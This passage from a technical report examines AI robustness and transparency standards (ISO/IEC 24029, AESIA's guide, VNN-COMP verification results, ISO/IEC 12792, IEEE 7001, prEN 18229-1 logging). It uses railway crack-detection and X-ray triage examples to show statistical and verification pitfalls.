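| Statistical reliability | The estimated probability that a perturbation violates a robustness property | Pass or fail |
| Separability | An estimate of the smallest perturbation that changes the decision | Comparing models |
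| Curvature | How sharply the surface formed by the outputs bends | Comparing models |

A short passage at the end of the draft deals with deliberate attacks. The tester sets a maximum perturbation size, searches for harmful changes within that limit and reports the share of inputs that the network misclassifies. The suggested search methods include the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which takes one step in the direction that most increases the network's error, and Projected Gradient Descent, which takes many smaller steps. The draft does not require a particular attack, although the result can depend heavily on which one the developer uses. For example, a network might misclassify 10% of photographs under the Fast Gradient Sign Method and 60% under Projected Gradient Descent.

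### Three kinds of dataset

Statistical tests often have no formal definition of a condition such as fog. In practice, the foggy photographs in the dataset define it, so a badly chosen dataset means testing for the wrong thing. ISO describes three types.

A common dataset is a single collection that represents one domain, such as ordinary track photographs. Testers usually combine it with an automated change, such as a program that adds fog. Instance-level contrastive data consist of pairs that differ only in the condition under test, such as photographs of the same piece of rail taken by a fixed camera on a clear day and a foggy one. Set-level contrastive data consist of two separate collections, one normal and one abnormal, which can come from different places and differ in size.

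Paired photographs make it easier to attribute a change to fog, since the rail, the camera and the crack stay the same. But pairs are hard to collect, and a crack may grow between two visits. Separate collections are easier to assemble, but they may differ in other ways. If most of the foggy photographs date from November, they may also show wet leaves, and the measured drop in performance will reflect both. The draft requires the main difference between the two sets to be the condition under test. Artificial fog avoids the wet leaves but may not look much like real fog.

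Developers can select existing data, transform it, generate new data or search a collection for matching pairs. They must document and justify their method, including any software they used. This is one of the more useful requirements for auditors, because they can then ask to see the software, such as a program that adds fog to images.

### How certain is a pass?

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95% of 1,000 normal photographs and 91% of 1,000 separate foggy ones. Before the test, the developer set the allowed drop at 5 percentage points. The measured drop is 4 points, so the system passes.

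Another 2,000 photographs would probably give a slightly different result. The usual formula for the standard error of a difference between two independent proportions is

> √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000 + 0.91 × 0.09 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0114

or about 1.14 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 2.2 points either way, so the confidence interval for the drop runs from about 1.8 to 6.2 points. The data are compatible with a system that comfortably meets the threshold and with one that misses it by more than a point.

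The threshold clauses in the draft do not require this interval. A system "shall be considered robust" if the measured performance drop is lower than the threshold, so a developer can follow these clauses without reporting any uncertainty. TR 24029-1 sets no requirements, but it describes an evaluator who performs "an appropriate statistical test" to decide whether the model is robust enough. One of the reliability methods in the draft also uses a hypothesis test.

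A classifier whose true drop is 6 points, from 95% to 89%, would still pass the 5-point test about one time in five. If its developer ran five such tests with new photographs and published the best result, the chance of at least one pass would be about two in three. When a model fails, the workflow in TR 24029-1 returns the developer to an earlier step, where the options include changing the metrics and planning new tests. Testing is meant to help developers improve a model after a failure, but a reader needs to know how many attempts came before the published one.

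A stricter rule would require the whole interval to lie below the threshold. With accuracies of 95% and 91%, that would take nearly 5,000 photographs of each kind. Paired data would help, because using the same photographs in both halves of the test narrows the interval. In the earlier case, where 50 answers became wrong and 10 became right, the interval for the same 4-point drop runs from about 2.5 to 5.5 points, so it still extends past the 5-point threshold.

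The draft sets no minimum sample size either. A company that got 19 out of 20 right on both clear and foggy photographs would report no drop, with a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points. An auditor could object that 20 photographs do not cover the domain, since the draft requires coverage "as much as possible", but could not cite a required number.

The draft does use confidence intervals in one example, on bootstrap resampling. The developer draws many new training sets from the original data, retrains the network on each and looks at how much the results vary. This shows how sensitive the training process is to its data, but the railway operator is buying one trained network and needs to know how far to trust the test of that network.

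Some researchers build a confidence level into the measure itself. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (2026) defines a measure for networks that output numbers. The tester adds random noise with standard deviation σ and finds the smallest value θ for which

> P(mean squared error ≤ θ) ≥ 1 − α

A smaller θ means a more robust network. If a program that estimates crack depth keeps its mean squared error at or below 0.4 square millimetres in 95% of random draws of noise, then θ is 0.4 for α = 0.05. This accounts for chance variation in the noise but not in which photographs ended up in the test set, so the tester would still need an interval for the latter.

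ISO has also started a project on uncertainty quantification in AI systems, TS 25223, which ISO listed as being at an early stage. It might fill the gap, although the title could refer to the uncertainty of a system's individual answers instead.

### When nothing fails

A test with no failures looks as if it leaves no uncertainty. Statisticians have a simple rule for this case, which is not in the draft. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives

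> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.3%. If the railway software examines a million photographs a year, it could still fail up to 3,000 times a year. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. One failure in 1,000 tests would raise the limit from 0.3% to about 0.47%.

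The rule holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. A thousand frames from one video of a foggy morning amount to far fewer than a thousand independent tests. A thousand noisy copies of a single photograph can support a claim only about that photograph. The rule also does not cover deliberate attacks, because they are not random.

### Who chooses the threshold and the perturbations?

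The developer sets the threshold for passing. ISO lists factors to consider, including the task, the domain, the use case and existing good practice, but gives no values. In the foggy-photograph example, the same classifier passes with an allowed drop of 5 points and fails with an allowed drop of 3. It also fails at 5 if the developer has to show that the whole confidence interval lies below the threshold.

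The choice of foggy photographs matters just as much. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 show light fog, in which the classifier is right 93% of the time, and 100 show dense fog, in which it is right 73% of the time. The overall score is 91%, as before, but accuracy drops by 2 points in light fog and 22 in dense fog. The draft requires a test of each part of the domain against its own threshold, but the developer chooses how to divide the domain, and the system passes if the developer treats all fog as one part.

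A shared benchmark prevents the developer from choosing the perturbations and lets customers compare products. Tamponi and colleagues describe existing benchmarks, including RobustBench, which tests resistance to attacks, and WILDS, which tests robustness to changes in the data. But they warn that benchmarks can become obsolete within months, and no general benchmark is likely to include fog on railway track.

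A minimum level of performance would limit the developer's freedom in another way. *Governance-as-Code* (2026), which turns requirements of the EU AI Act into automated checks, calculates the threshold as

> threshold = max(floor, claimed level − tolerated loss)

The claimed level comes from the developer's own documentation, and the floor comes from an outside source, such as a published benchmark. If the developer claims 95% and tolerates a loss of 5 percentage points, the threshold without a floor is 90%, so a score of 91% passes, but it fails if the floor is 92%. The check still compares a measured rate directly with the threshold, so adding a floor does not address sampling error. Someone, such as a sector committee, must also supply the floor.

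### The Spanish guide

Developers of high-risk systems in Spain can also use AESIA's robustness guide (AESIA, 2025), which was revised on 10 December 2025, two days after the date on the draft of Part 3. The guide came out of a pilot project with companies and prospective regulators, and AESIA presents it as a stopgap until harmonised standards are ready. It adapts the six-step workflow from TR 24029-1 for AI systems in general, not only neural networks.

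Like the ISO draft, the guide lets the developer choose metrics and thresholds. Its annex lists many metrics and warns that the area under the ROC curve, a common summary of how well a classifier separates two categories, can be misleading when one category is rare. The guide sets few numbers. For example, in the test that replaces 5% of the words in each report, AESIA does not limit how many reports may change category.

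The guide is less clear than the draft about when to set thresholds. In an example about software that recommends employees for promotion, the design team sets a threshold for each robustness property at the start. But a note to the example allows developers to choose threshold values during development and describes such a value as "not necessarily specified in advance". The note may refer to settings inside the model, such as the score at which the model recommends a promotion. If it refers to robustness thresholds, a developer could choose the pass mark after seeing the results. A company that wants to follow both documents can avoid this problem by recording its thresholds before verification begins.

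AESIA gives more detail than ISO on what should happen when robustness declines in use. The developer documents minimum values for the robustness metrics and provides a way to alert a human operator or shut the system down if it cannot meet them. Customers get dashboards that display the metrics. In the promotion example, a fault in a data source could leave the system with too little information about some employees, so the system lists every employee about whom it has less information than average and alerts staff to fill the gaps.

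The guide also distinguishes two reasons why a model gets worse. The inputs can change, as when a railway operator moves its cameras to a wetter region. The correct answer for the same input can also change. If the operator installs a new type of rail with a harmless seam, a dark line that used to indicate a crack no longer does. The developer can detect the first kind of change from new photographs alone, but needs the correct answers for those photographs to detect the second.

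The section headed "Certification of model robustness" is the weakest part of the guide. AESIA suggests providing guarantees through the Hippocratic License, RAIL and a seal from a foundation. The first two are software licences, which restrict what people may do with a program. A developer can attach one to untested software, so it is not evidence of robustness or certification by an independent body.

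Elsewhere AESIA writes that statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system maintains its robustness, but that "to test it requires some form of formal analysis". "Test" is probably a mistranslation of the Spanish verb *probar*, which can also mean "prove". With "prove", the sentence is accurate, because a finite sample cannot cover every input.

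## What can a mathematical proof of robustness establish?

AESIA's sentence closely follows one in the introduction to ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023). The ISO/IEC sentence uses the verb "proving". The standard explains how to choose and apply formal methods, which prove that a property holds instead of testing it on samples. It is 23 pages long and costs 135 Swiss francs.

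The standard describes three steps. The developer writes the network as a mathematical function, writes the requirement as a mathematical statement, and runs a program, usually called a verifier, to check whether the function meets the requirement. The verifier returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. For the railway software, a counterexample would be an altered photograph that changes the software's answer.

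Under Part 2, a developer who wants to prove that a network keeps performing on noisy inputs must express a stability property. The criterion for checking it must state at least the set of inputs, the set of outputs and the property expected. Two networks can be compared accurately only if they have the same task, domain and objective. If one network withstands changes of 1 grey level on 90% of photographs and another withstands 2 grey levels on 80%, these figures don't show which is more robust.

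Two of the definitions need care. According to a note in the standard, a more sensitive network is "less likely" to change its outputs when input changes are informative, which is presumably a mistake for "more likely". ISO/IEC also defines model checking as the "formal expression of a theory", although the term normally means a systematic search through the possible states of a system.

### Local robustness as a formula

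Local robustness is stability around a single input, with a distance ε limiting the permitted changes. If c(x) is the network's decision on an input x, the requirement is

> c(x′) = c(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for distance, commonly measured as the largest change to any single input value. With this measure, ε = 2 means that each pixel in the railway company's photographs can become up to 2 grey levels lighter or darker, independently of the others. Each pixel then has up to five possible values, so a proof covers up to 5^10,000 versions of one photograph.

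ISO/IEC allows a developer to ask either whether the decision is stable at a given distance or what the largest distance is at which it is stable.

A larger distance is not always a better target. Suppose a faint crack is 15 grey levels darker than the rail around it. At ε = 8, the permitted changes include lightening the crack by 8 levels and darkening the rail by 8, which removes the dark line. Software that still reported a crack would be stable, but the picture would no longer show one.

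### An example by interval arithmetic

A simple example is a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. ReLU, a function used in many neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

> h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
>
> h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
>
> y = h1 + h2 − 0.5

A positive y means "accept". For x1 = 1.0 and x2 = 0.5, both hidden units equal 0.5, so y is 0.5 and the output is "accept".

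Interval arithmetic tests whether small changes could reverse this decision by replacing each number with a range. For example, the lowest possible value of x1 − x2 is the lowest x1 minus the highest x2.

| Quantity | Range at ε = 0.1 | Range at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| x2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| h1 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| h2 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
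| y, by interval arithmetic | 0.1 to 0.9 | −0.3 to 1.3 |
| y, exactly | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.9 |

A few additions and subtractions are enough to prove that at ε = 0.1 the output cannot fall below 0.1, and therefore that the decision is stable.

At ε = 0.2 the lower bound is −0.3, so the proof fails even though the network is stable. The bound is too low because interval arithmetic combines the lowest h1, which occurs at x2 = 0.7, with the lowest h2, which occurs at x2 = 0.3, and x2 cannot have both values at once. Both hidden units stay positive throughout this range, so x2 cancels out and y = 2·x1 − 1.5. The exact minimum of y is therefore 0.1.

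The decision is stable at every distance below 0.25, but interval arithmetic can prove this only for distances below 0.125. At ε = 0.3, the input x1 = 0.7, x2 = 0.5 is a real counterexample, because the output is −0.1 and the network rejects.

The error grows as a network gets deeper, because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) replaced a tighter method with interval arithmetic for parts of several digit classifiers. The bounds on the output scores moved by less than 6 units in a four-layer network and by almost 800 in a six-layer one.

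### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses these definitions. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete, as the failure at ε = 0.2 shows. An inconclusive result from a method like this is not evidence of a fault in the network.

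A program can also be complete without being sound. Suppose it searches for a harmful change and declares the network stable whenever it finds none. It will approve every stable network, since there is no harmful change to find, but it will also approve any unstable network whose harmful changes it misses. Such an attack-based test can be useful, but a report should never describe its result as a proof.

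### The main techniques

Abstract interpretation tracks a simple shape that is certain to contain all the values a network could produce. Interval arithmetic is its most basic version, with a box as the shape. Many verifiers use a zonotope instead. The definition in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) starts at a centre and allows movement by a limited amount along each of several directions. In the example at ε = 0.2, with e1 and e2 each free to vary between −1 and 1, the calculation runs

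> x1 = 1 + 0.2·e1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.2·e2
>
> h1 = 0.5 + 0.2·e1 − 0.2·e2
>
> h2 = 0.5 + 0.2·e1 + 0.2·e2
>
> y = 0.5 + 0.4·e1

The two e2 terms cancel, giving the exact range of y, from 0.1 to 0.9. A zonotope records that both hidden units depend on the same x2. It loses precision only when a ReLU's input could be either negative or positive, because the ReLU's output then bends at zero and the verifier must enclose the bend in a straight-sided shape. CROWN, another widely used method, tracks shared inputs by bounding the output between two linear functions of them.

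In constraint solving, a solver searches for an input that lies within the permitted distance and reverses the decision. The property holds if the solver proves that no such input exists, and any such input it finds is a counterexample.

Mixed-integer optimisation looks for the smallest possible output. Ordinary linear optimisation cannot represent a ReLU, so the verifier adds a switch z that is either 0 or 1. For a ReLU with input a, output h and known limits l < 0 < u on a, the constraints are

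> h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h ≤ u·z, h ≤ a − l·(1 − z)

They force h = a when z = 1 and h = 0 when z = 0. At ε = 0.3 the example needs two switches, so there are at most four cases, and the smallest output is −0.1. With 300 switches there are up to 2^300 cases, a number with 91 digits. Solvers can rule out many cases at once, but as Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain, the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method is always fast.

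The strongest verifiers combine these ideas in a procedure called branch and bound. They first run a method that needs little computation, then split the problem if the result is inconclusive and try again on each part. If we cut the range of x2 at ε = 0.2 into five equal slices, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.02 on every slice, and the five proofs together prove the result for the whole range.

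The ISO/IEC standard matches techniques to types of network. Most of these pairings are uncontroversial, but the one for recurrent networks, which process data in sequence, needs a caveat. The standard describes training a simpler "shadow model" that approximates the network and checking the shadow model instead. A proof about the shadow model may not hold for the original network, so a report would also need a proven limit on the difference between the two.

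### How large a network can a verifier handle?

The best evidence comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which the organisers run every verifier on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reported eleven teams and 24 sets in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

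The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on five of the sets show how much the sets vary in difficulty.

| Problem set | Parameters in each network | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
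| Traffic signs, binarized networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The headline figure is 138 million parameters, but size is a poor guide to difficulty. The VGG-16 problems range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values, and the verifier had an average of 20 minutes for each. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller and gave it more trouble. ISO/IEC identifies the reason as self-attention, the mechanism by which transformers combine information from different parts of an input. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2026 paper that applies shapes related to zonotopes to pretrained transformers, also lists several other steps that force a verifier to approximate. <br>

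Two of the three traffic-sign networks classify more than 95% of German signs correctly, but no verifier proved any property, and the winning verifier found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 problems.

These percentages do not describe typical networks, because the people who propose the problems choose which ones to include. For the transformers, they removed images that a simple method could verify or for which an attack had found a counterexample. One verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 remaining problems, 77 more than the winner. This is weak evidence that ACT is better, because a false claim of proof would be hard to catch in a set with hardly any known counterexamples, and the organisers counted ten of ACT's results on other sets as incorrect.

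Verifiers can calculate bounds for even larger networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin did so for a network with one hidden layer and about 1.07 billion weights, and halved the memory needed on each graphics processor by splitting the work between two. Their experiment measured memory, so it shows that the calculation fits on current hardware, but not that the bounds would be tight enough to prove anything useful about a trained network of that size.

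### Certified accuracy

Researchers often summarise many proofs as certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that the answer stays correct within the chosen distance. Ladner and colleagues give figures for classifiers trained to be easier to verify. Each row below covers 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The distances are fractions of the full brightness range, so 2/255 is two steps out of 255.

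| Images and distance | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

In the first row, the gap between ordinary and certified accuracy is about 25 percentage points. More than half of it consists of images on which the verifier ran out of time, and some of these may well be stable. Aiming for a larger distance lowers ordinary accuracy, and the network in the second row gets only 57.74% of unaltered images right. A customer would have to decide whether protection against changes of eight brightness steps justifies that many everyday mistakes, and for most uses it probably doesn't.

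### Can the verifier itself be wrong?

A verifier is software and can have bugs. The competition awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect result for the winner and 94 for NeuralSAT, which still came fourth. The count includes cases where a tool claimed a counterexample but didn't provide a valid one. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second. It settled 3,108 problems in the main track and had no incorrect results.

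Anyone can easily check a counterexample by running the network on the altered input. A proof is harder to check because the verifier usually outputs only its verdict. The organisers hope eventually to require verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, an assessor can run a second, independently written verifier on the same problems and investigate any disagreement.

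### What a small distance leaves out

A local proof with ε = 2 covers only images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 2 grey levels. Fog that turns a dark rail from grey level 50 to 95 changes each of the rail's pixels by 45 levels, which is far outside that range. Proofs around one hospital's scans also don't apply to a scan from another hospital, because it is a different image, taken with a different machine and of a different patient.

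ISO/IEC recognises this gap and writes of "proxy specifications", which stand in for changes in the environment. A developer can sometimes write a better proxy than pixel distance. For example, a simple formula for fog blends each pixel x with a light grey:

> x′ = (1 − t)·x + t·200, for every t from 0 to 0.3

A verifier can check all values of t, including the change from 50 to 95. The proof then covers only this formula. Real fog is thicker in the distance and blurs edges, so someone still has to compare the formula with photographs of real fog.

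Two problem sets in the 2026 competition show what this approach can now prove. In one, a camera moves through a realistic indoor scene, and the winner proved that the classification was stable in 93 of 100 cases. But the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre and 0.00025 degrees. In the other, a second neural network generates slanted versions of handwritten digits, and six verifiers settled all 72 problems, proving 64 and finding counterexamples to 8. These proofs cover the images that the second network can generate, which may differ from the slanted digits people write.

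Global properties, which do not depend on chosen inputs, are practical for ACAS Xu. Its five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers can state a rule for a whole range of situations. Verification used to take seconds to days per problem, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

### The network on the device

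Most proofs treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers round, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. The order can vary with the processor, the software library and the number of inputs in a batch.

Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier can be sound for a network's exact mathematical function but unsound for the deployed network. They tested several well-known verifiers, including an earlier verifier related to the 2026 winner, and none reliably covered every result that a deployed network could produce. Running the verifier at higher precision does not help if the device uses lower precision. They expect a practical solution to need strong assumptions about the device, such as a fixed order of operations that the verifier follows exactly.

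How much this matters depends on the margin and on who built the network. In the worked example, the output stays at least 0.1 above the boundary, which is far more than the ordinary rounding errors in such a small calculation. A proof with a margin of 0.0000001 would be much less reassuring. If the assessor does not trust the supplier, even a comfortable margin is not enough, because someone could design a network to behave differently on particular hardware. In either case, a less precise version of the network for the trackside cameras would need its own proof.

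### What an assessor may write

Suppose an assessor runs a verifier on all 5,000 of the railway company's test photographs. A justified report could read:

> We examined version 2.4 of the network on 5,000 photographs chosen before the analysis. For 4,310 (86.2%), the network's answer is correct, and the verifier proved that changing any or all pixels by up to 2 grey levels cannot alter it. For 420, the answer is correct, but the verifier found a change within this limit that alters it. For 150, the answer is correct, but the verifier reached no result within 1,000 seconds. The network misclassified the other 120. The proofs apply to the network in exact arithmetic. We ran all 420 counterexamples on the trackside device and confirmed them.

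The report should also name the verifier, its version and its settings, so that others can repeat the work. It should give the full counts, because a company could otherwise publish 4,310 successful proofs and leave out the 420 counterexamples.

If the photographs are a random sample of daylight photographs of dry track, the assessor can also estimate that the same procedure would yield a correct answer with a proof for about 86% of all such photographs, give or take 1 percentage point. Each proof is certain within its assumptions, but the percentage for all such photographs is an estimate based on 5,000 of them.

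The assessor may not write that the software "is robust", that it "cannot be fooled" or that it works in fog. "Verified according to ISO/IEC 24029-2" would also mislead many readers, because a developer can follow the standard and find a counterexample in every check.

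## What do the standards mean by transparency, and what do they ask developers to disclose?

In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, transparency means that "appropriate information about the system is made available to relevant stakeholders". Stakeholders are the people and organisations that can affect the system or be affected by it.

The words "appropriate" and "relevant" leave open what to disclose and to whom. Suppose a company sells a triage tool that sorts chest X-rays so that radiologists read the most urgent ones first. A radiologist needs to know that the tool was not trained on X-rays of children. The hospital's buyer wants error rates, and a patient may only want to know that software helped decide how long they waited. A document that satisfies the buyer could be useless to the patient, so developers who claim transparency should specify the audience.

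### Explainability and traceability

People often say "transparency" when they mean explainability, which concerns individual results. ISO/IEC 22989, the general AI vocabulary, defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind a result in a way people can understand. ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification from 2025, describes methods for achieving it. For the X-ray tool, one method would be a heat map marking the areas of the image that most influenced its priority.

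The draft European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, defines traceability as the ability to trace an AI system and its history, from specification and development to operation and retirement. If a patient's X-ray waited too long, traceability would let an investigator find out which version of the tool ranked it, and when.

These properties don't always occur together. A company could publish everything about a neural network, including every weight, and still be unable to explain why the network ranked one X-ray above another. A competitor could build its tool from five rules that any radiologist would understand, but keep the rules secret.

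### The ISO/IEC taxonomy

The international standard on AI transparency is ISO/IEC 12792, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025). CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2025) is the European edition and has the same text. Standards bodies in 34 countries had until May 2026 to adopt it as a national standard.

This taxonomy is a systematic classification of "information elements", the facts that someone could disclose about an AI system. Its aims include giving people with different backgrounds the same terms and providing a basis for later standards on transparency in particular technologies, industries or regions.

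The elements fall into four levels, each with its own clause.

| Level | Some of the elements | A question about the X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Labour practices, consumer needs, environmental effects | Will the tool change what radiologists do all day? |
| System | Intended purposes, functional limitations, precluded uses, expected inputs, testing | May the hospital use it on children? |
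| Model | Type of technology, how the developer built the model, computing costs, functional correctness | How often does the model miss a collapsed lung? |
| Dataset | Provenance, properties, biases, preparation, maintenance | Which hospitals supplied the training X-rays? |

The context level is broader than most technical documentation and can include the concerns of workers and consumers, as well as environmental measures such as a product's carbon footprint. At the model level, the taxonomy has an entry for "evolutive" systems, whose behaviour can change without any explicit action by the developer, for example because they keep learning from their users. A hospital would want to know whether its triage tool is one of these, because test results from January might no longer apply in June.

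Datasets have their own level because developers reuse them. If five companies train models on the same collection of X-rays, they can all refer to one description of it.

The rest of the taxonomy is modular for the same reason. Suppose the triage company builds its tool on a general-purpose image model that another company has released openly. It can describe its own system, refer to the supplier's description of the model, and add a description of any model it trained itself. It can also leave out recommended and precluded uses from the supplier's list if they have nothing to do with triage, such as analysing satellite images. But if the supplier had warned against medical use, leaving out that warning would be a serious failure of transparency.

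The standard describes how the elements relate to the objectives of different stakeholders. For example, a customer uses the information to decide whether a system suits its situation, and an auditor to assess whether the system meets requirements. One element can serve several people. If the company states that its tool performs worse on X-rays from portable machines, a radiologist knows when to be careful and a buyer can compare the tool with others. After an accident, an investigator can use the statement to show that the company knew about the problem.

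### How much is enough?

The taxonomy does not answer this question. For any AI system, all four levels "can be considered", which is neither a requirement nor a recommendation. ISO/IEC also lists reasons for leaving elements out:

- Some do not apply. A description of language varieties makes no sense for a system that only reads images.
- Some are impossible to supply. A developer cannot compare a new kind of system with alternatives that do not exist.
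- Some could do harm or break an agreement. Publishing source code can give away proprietary work, a contract may forbid naming a dataset's funder, and revealing what data labellers earned can conflict with their privacy.

The published edition gives these limits their own heading, which the draft lacked. The Slovenian standards body, SIST, circulated that draft, *Information technology* (2024), for comment, and it still turns up in searches.

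An organisation can also weigh the benefits and drawbacks of disclosing each element and decide how much transparency its use case needs. This is reasonable up to a point, since a spam filter does not need lengthy documentation, but the organisation making the decision is usually the one that disclosure would embarrass. Even the example about labellers' pay is less clear-cut than it seems, because an average over 200 labellers would rarely reveal what any one of them earned.

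A hospital that reads "Our documentation follows ISO/IEC 12792" therefore learns which headings the company used, but not how many it filled in or how well. One company could truthfully make this claim with three pages of documentation and another with sixty. A hospital can solve this by listing in its contract the elements it wants, and a committee for medical imaging could solve it for the whole field by writing a sector standard that makes some elements compulsory.

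### Graded levels in IEEE 7001

IEEE, the international engineering association, took a different approach in IEEE 7001-2021, which covers autonomous systems. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft standard, which grades transparency from level 0 (none) to level 5 separately for five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and expert advisers in legal or administrative proceedings.

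For users, the draft levels worked roughly as follows.

| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 1 | Written information with example scenarios and the general principles of operation |
| 2 | Interactive training material |
| 3 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system has just done |
| 4 | An explanation, on request, of what the system would do in a given situation |
| 5 | A continuous explanation, adapted to the user |

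An assessor checks whether the tool has the feature that level 3 calls for. It does if a radiologist can click on an X-ray and see a reason for its priority. Two assessors are likely to agree on this, but agreement is harder to reach with a phrase like "appropriate information".

The separate grades are also useful because a tool that gives radiologists good explanations may offer patients nothing, and an overall score would hide this. However, the scheme covers little about training data or carbon footprints, and ISO/IEC 12792 is much better on those. A level also shows only that an explanation exists, not that it is accurate. Somebody still has to choose which level to require. For example, a hospital could reasonably ask for level 3 for its radiologists and level 1 for its patients.

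### Logs: transparency after the event

Logs supplement the documentation of what a system should do by recording what it did. The draft prEN 18229-1, which went out for enquiry in May 2026, requires AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life cycle. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, let the provider monitor the system after it goes on sale, and let the organisation using it monitor its operation. Systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces in a crowd, have additional requirements. These requirements closely follow the AI Act, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 12*.

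An event is any change of state or circumstances, or an expected change that does not happen. The second kind may matter more for the X-ray tool. If the tool crashes and never assigns a priority to an image, a log that recorded only completed results would contain no record of the patient.

The provider has to determine how much traceability the tool needs for its intended purpose. To do this, it identifies hazardous situations, in which people are exposed to a possible source of harm, and answers a set of questions about them. The answers determine which additional requirements apply. For example, if any of the associated harm is irreversible, the provider has to keep the logs for as long as it can take to identify the harm and attribute it.

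This rule can affect which mistakes a company is able to investigate. If the tool gives low priority to an X-ray showing a collapsed lung, doctors will probably discover the mistake within hours or days, but if the X-ray shows an early tumour, they might discover the cancer only 18 months later. A company that deleted its logs after six months could investigate the first mistake but not the second. Harm here means injury to health or interference with fundamental rights, and damage to property counts only if it can lead to one of these.

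prEN 18229-1 is incomplete on its own because it lists three other documents as normative references, which means that some or all of their content counts as requirements. These documents cover quality management, risk management and, in ISO/IEC 24970, the technical side of logging. National bodies voted on a draft of ISO/IEC 24970, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), between November 2025 and February 2026. DIN's project entry for the standard, *Artificial intelligence*, lists a final draft dated 2026.

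According to the 2025 draft, a log entry can contain a timestamp, the source of the entry, a code for the type of event, the data themselves and an indication of severity. One entry for the X-ray tool might read:

> 02:14:07 — version 3.1 — image 58213 — score 0.12 — priority low

Three kinds of event can trigger a log entry. The first occurs in ordinary operation, such as a software error or an unusual input. The second comes from automated monitoring, such as when a program detects that the model's behaviour has drifted. The third is human intervention, such as when a radiologist overrides the priority the tool assigned.

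Logging everything is impractical, so the draft requires providers to decide which events to detect and which to record based on risk. The provider has to explain and justify its criteria in the technical documentation, which must also cover any storage limits, any privacy constraints, the accuracy of the timestamps and how the system handles failures such as a full log memory. If a system does not log overrides, for example, an auditor can ask for the provider's written justification.

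The requirement to make it possible to connect related entries is weaker. It applies only if doing so is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible, so a reluctant company could avoid it by arguing that any one of these conditions is not met. According to the introduction, nobody can fully know what is important to log until the system is running. By then the first accident may have happened. The requirement in prEN 18229-1 to keep reassessing which events to log partly addresses this problem.

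Access to logs is also limited. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrotechnical association, explains that the ISO/IEC draft gives third parties access only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage, confidentiality and eventual deletion. This protects patients, whose X-rays and names might otherwise circulate, but patients will usually depend on a hospital, a company or an authority to read the log for them.

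Nobody can tell from a log alone whether the tool's answer was right. The entry above would look the same whether image 58213 showed a healthy chest or a collapsed lung that the tool missed. To find the missed cases, someone has to compare the log with the radiologists' final reports. The hospital has those reports but the company often doesn't, so neither may notice the problem on its own.

### The European draft on transparency

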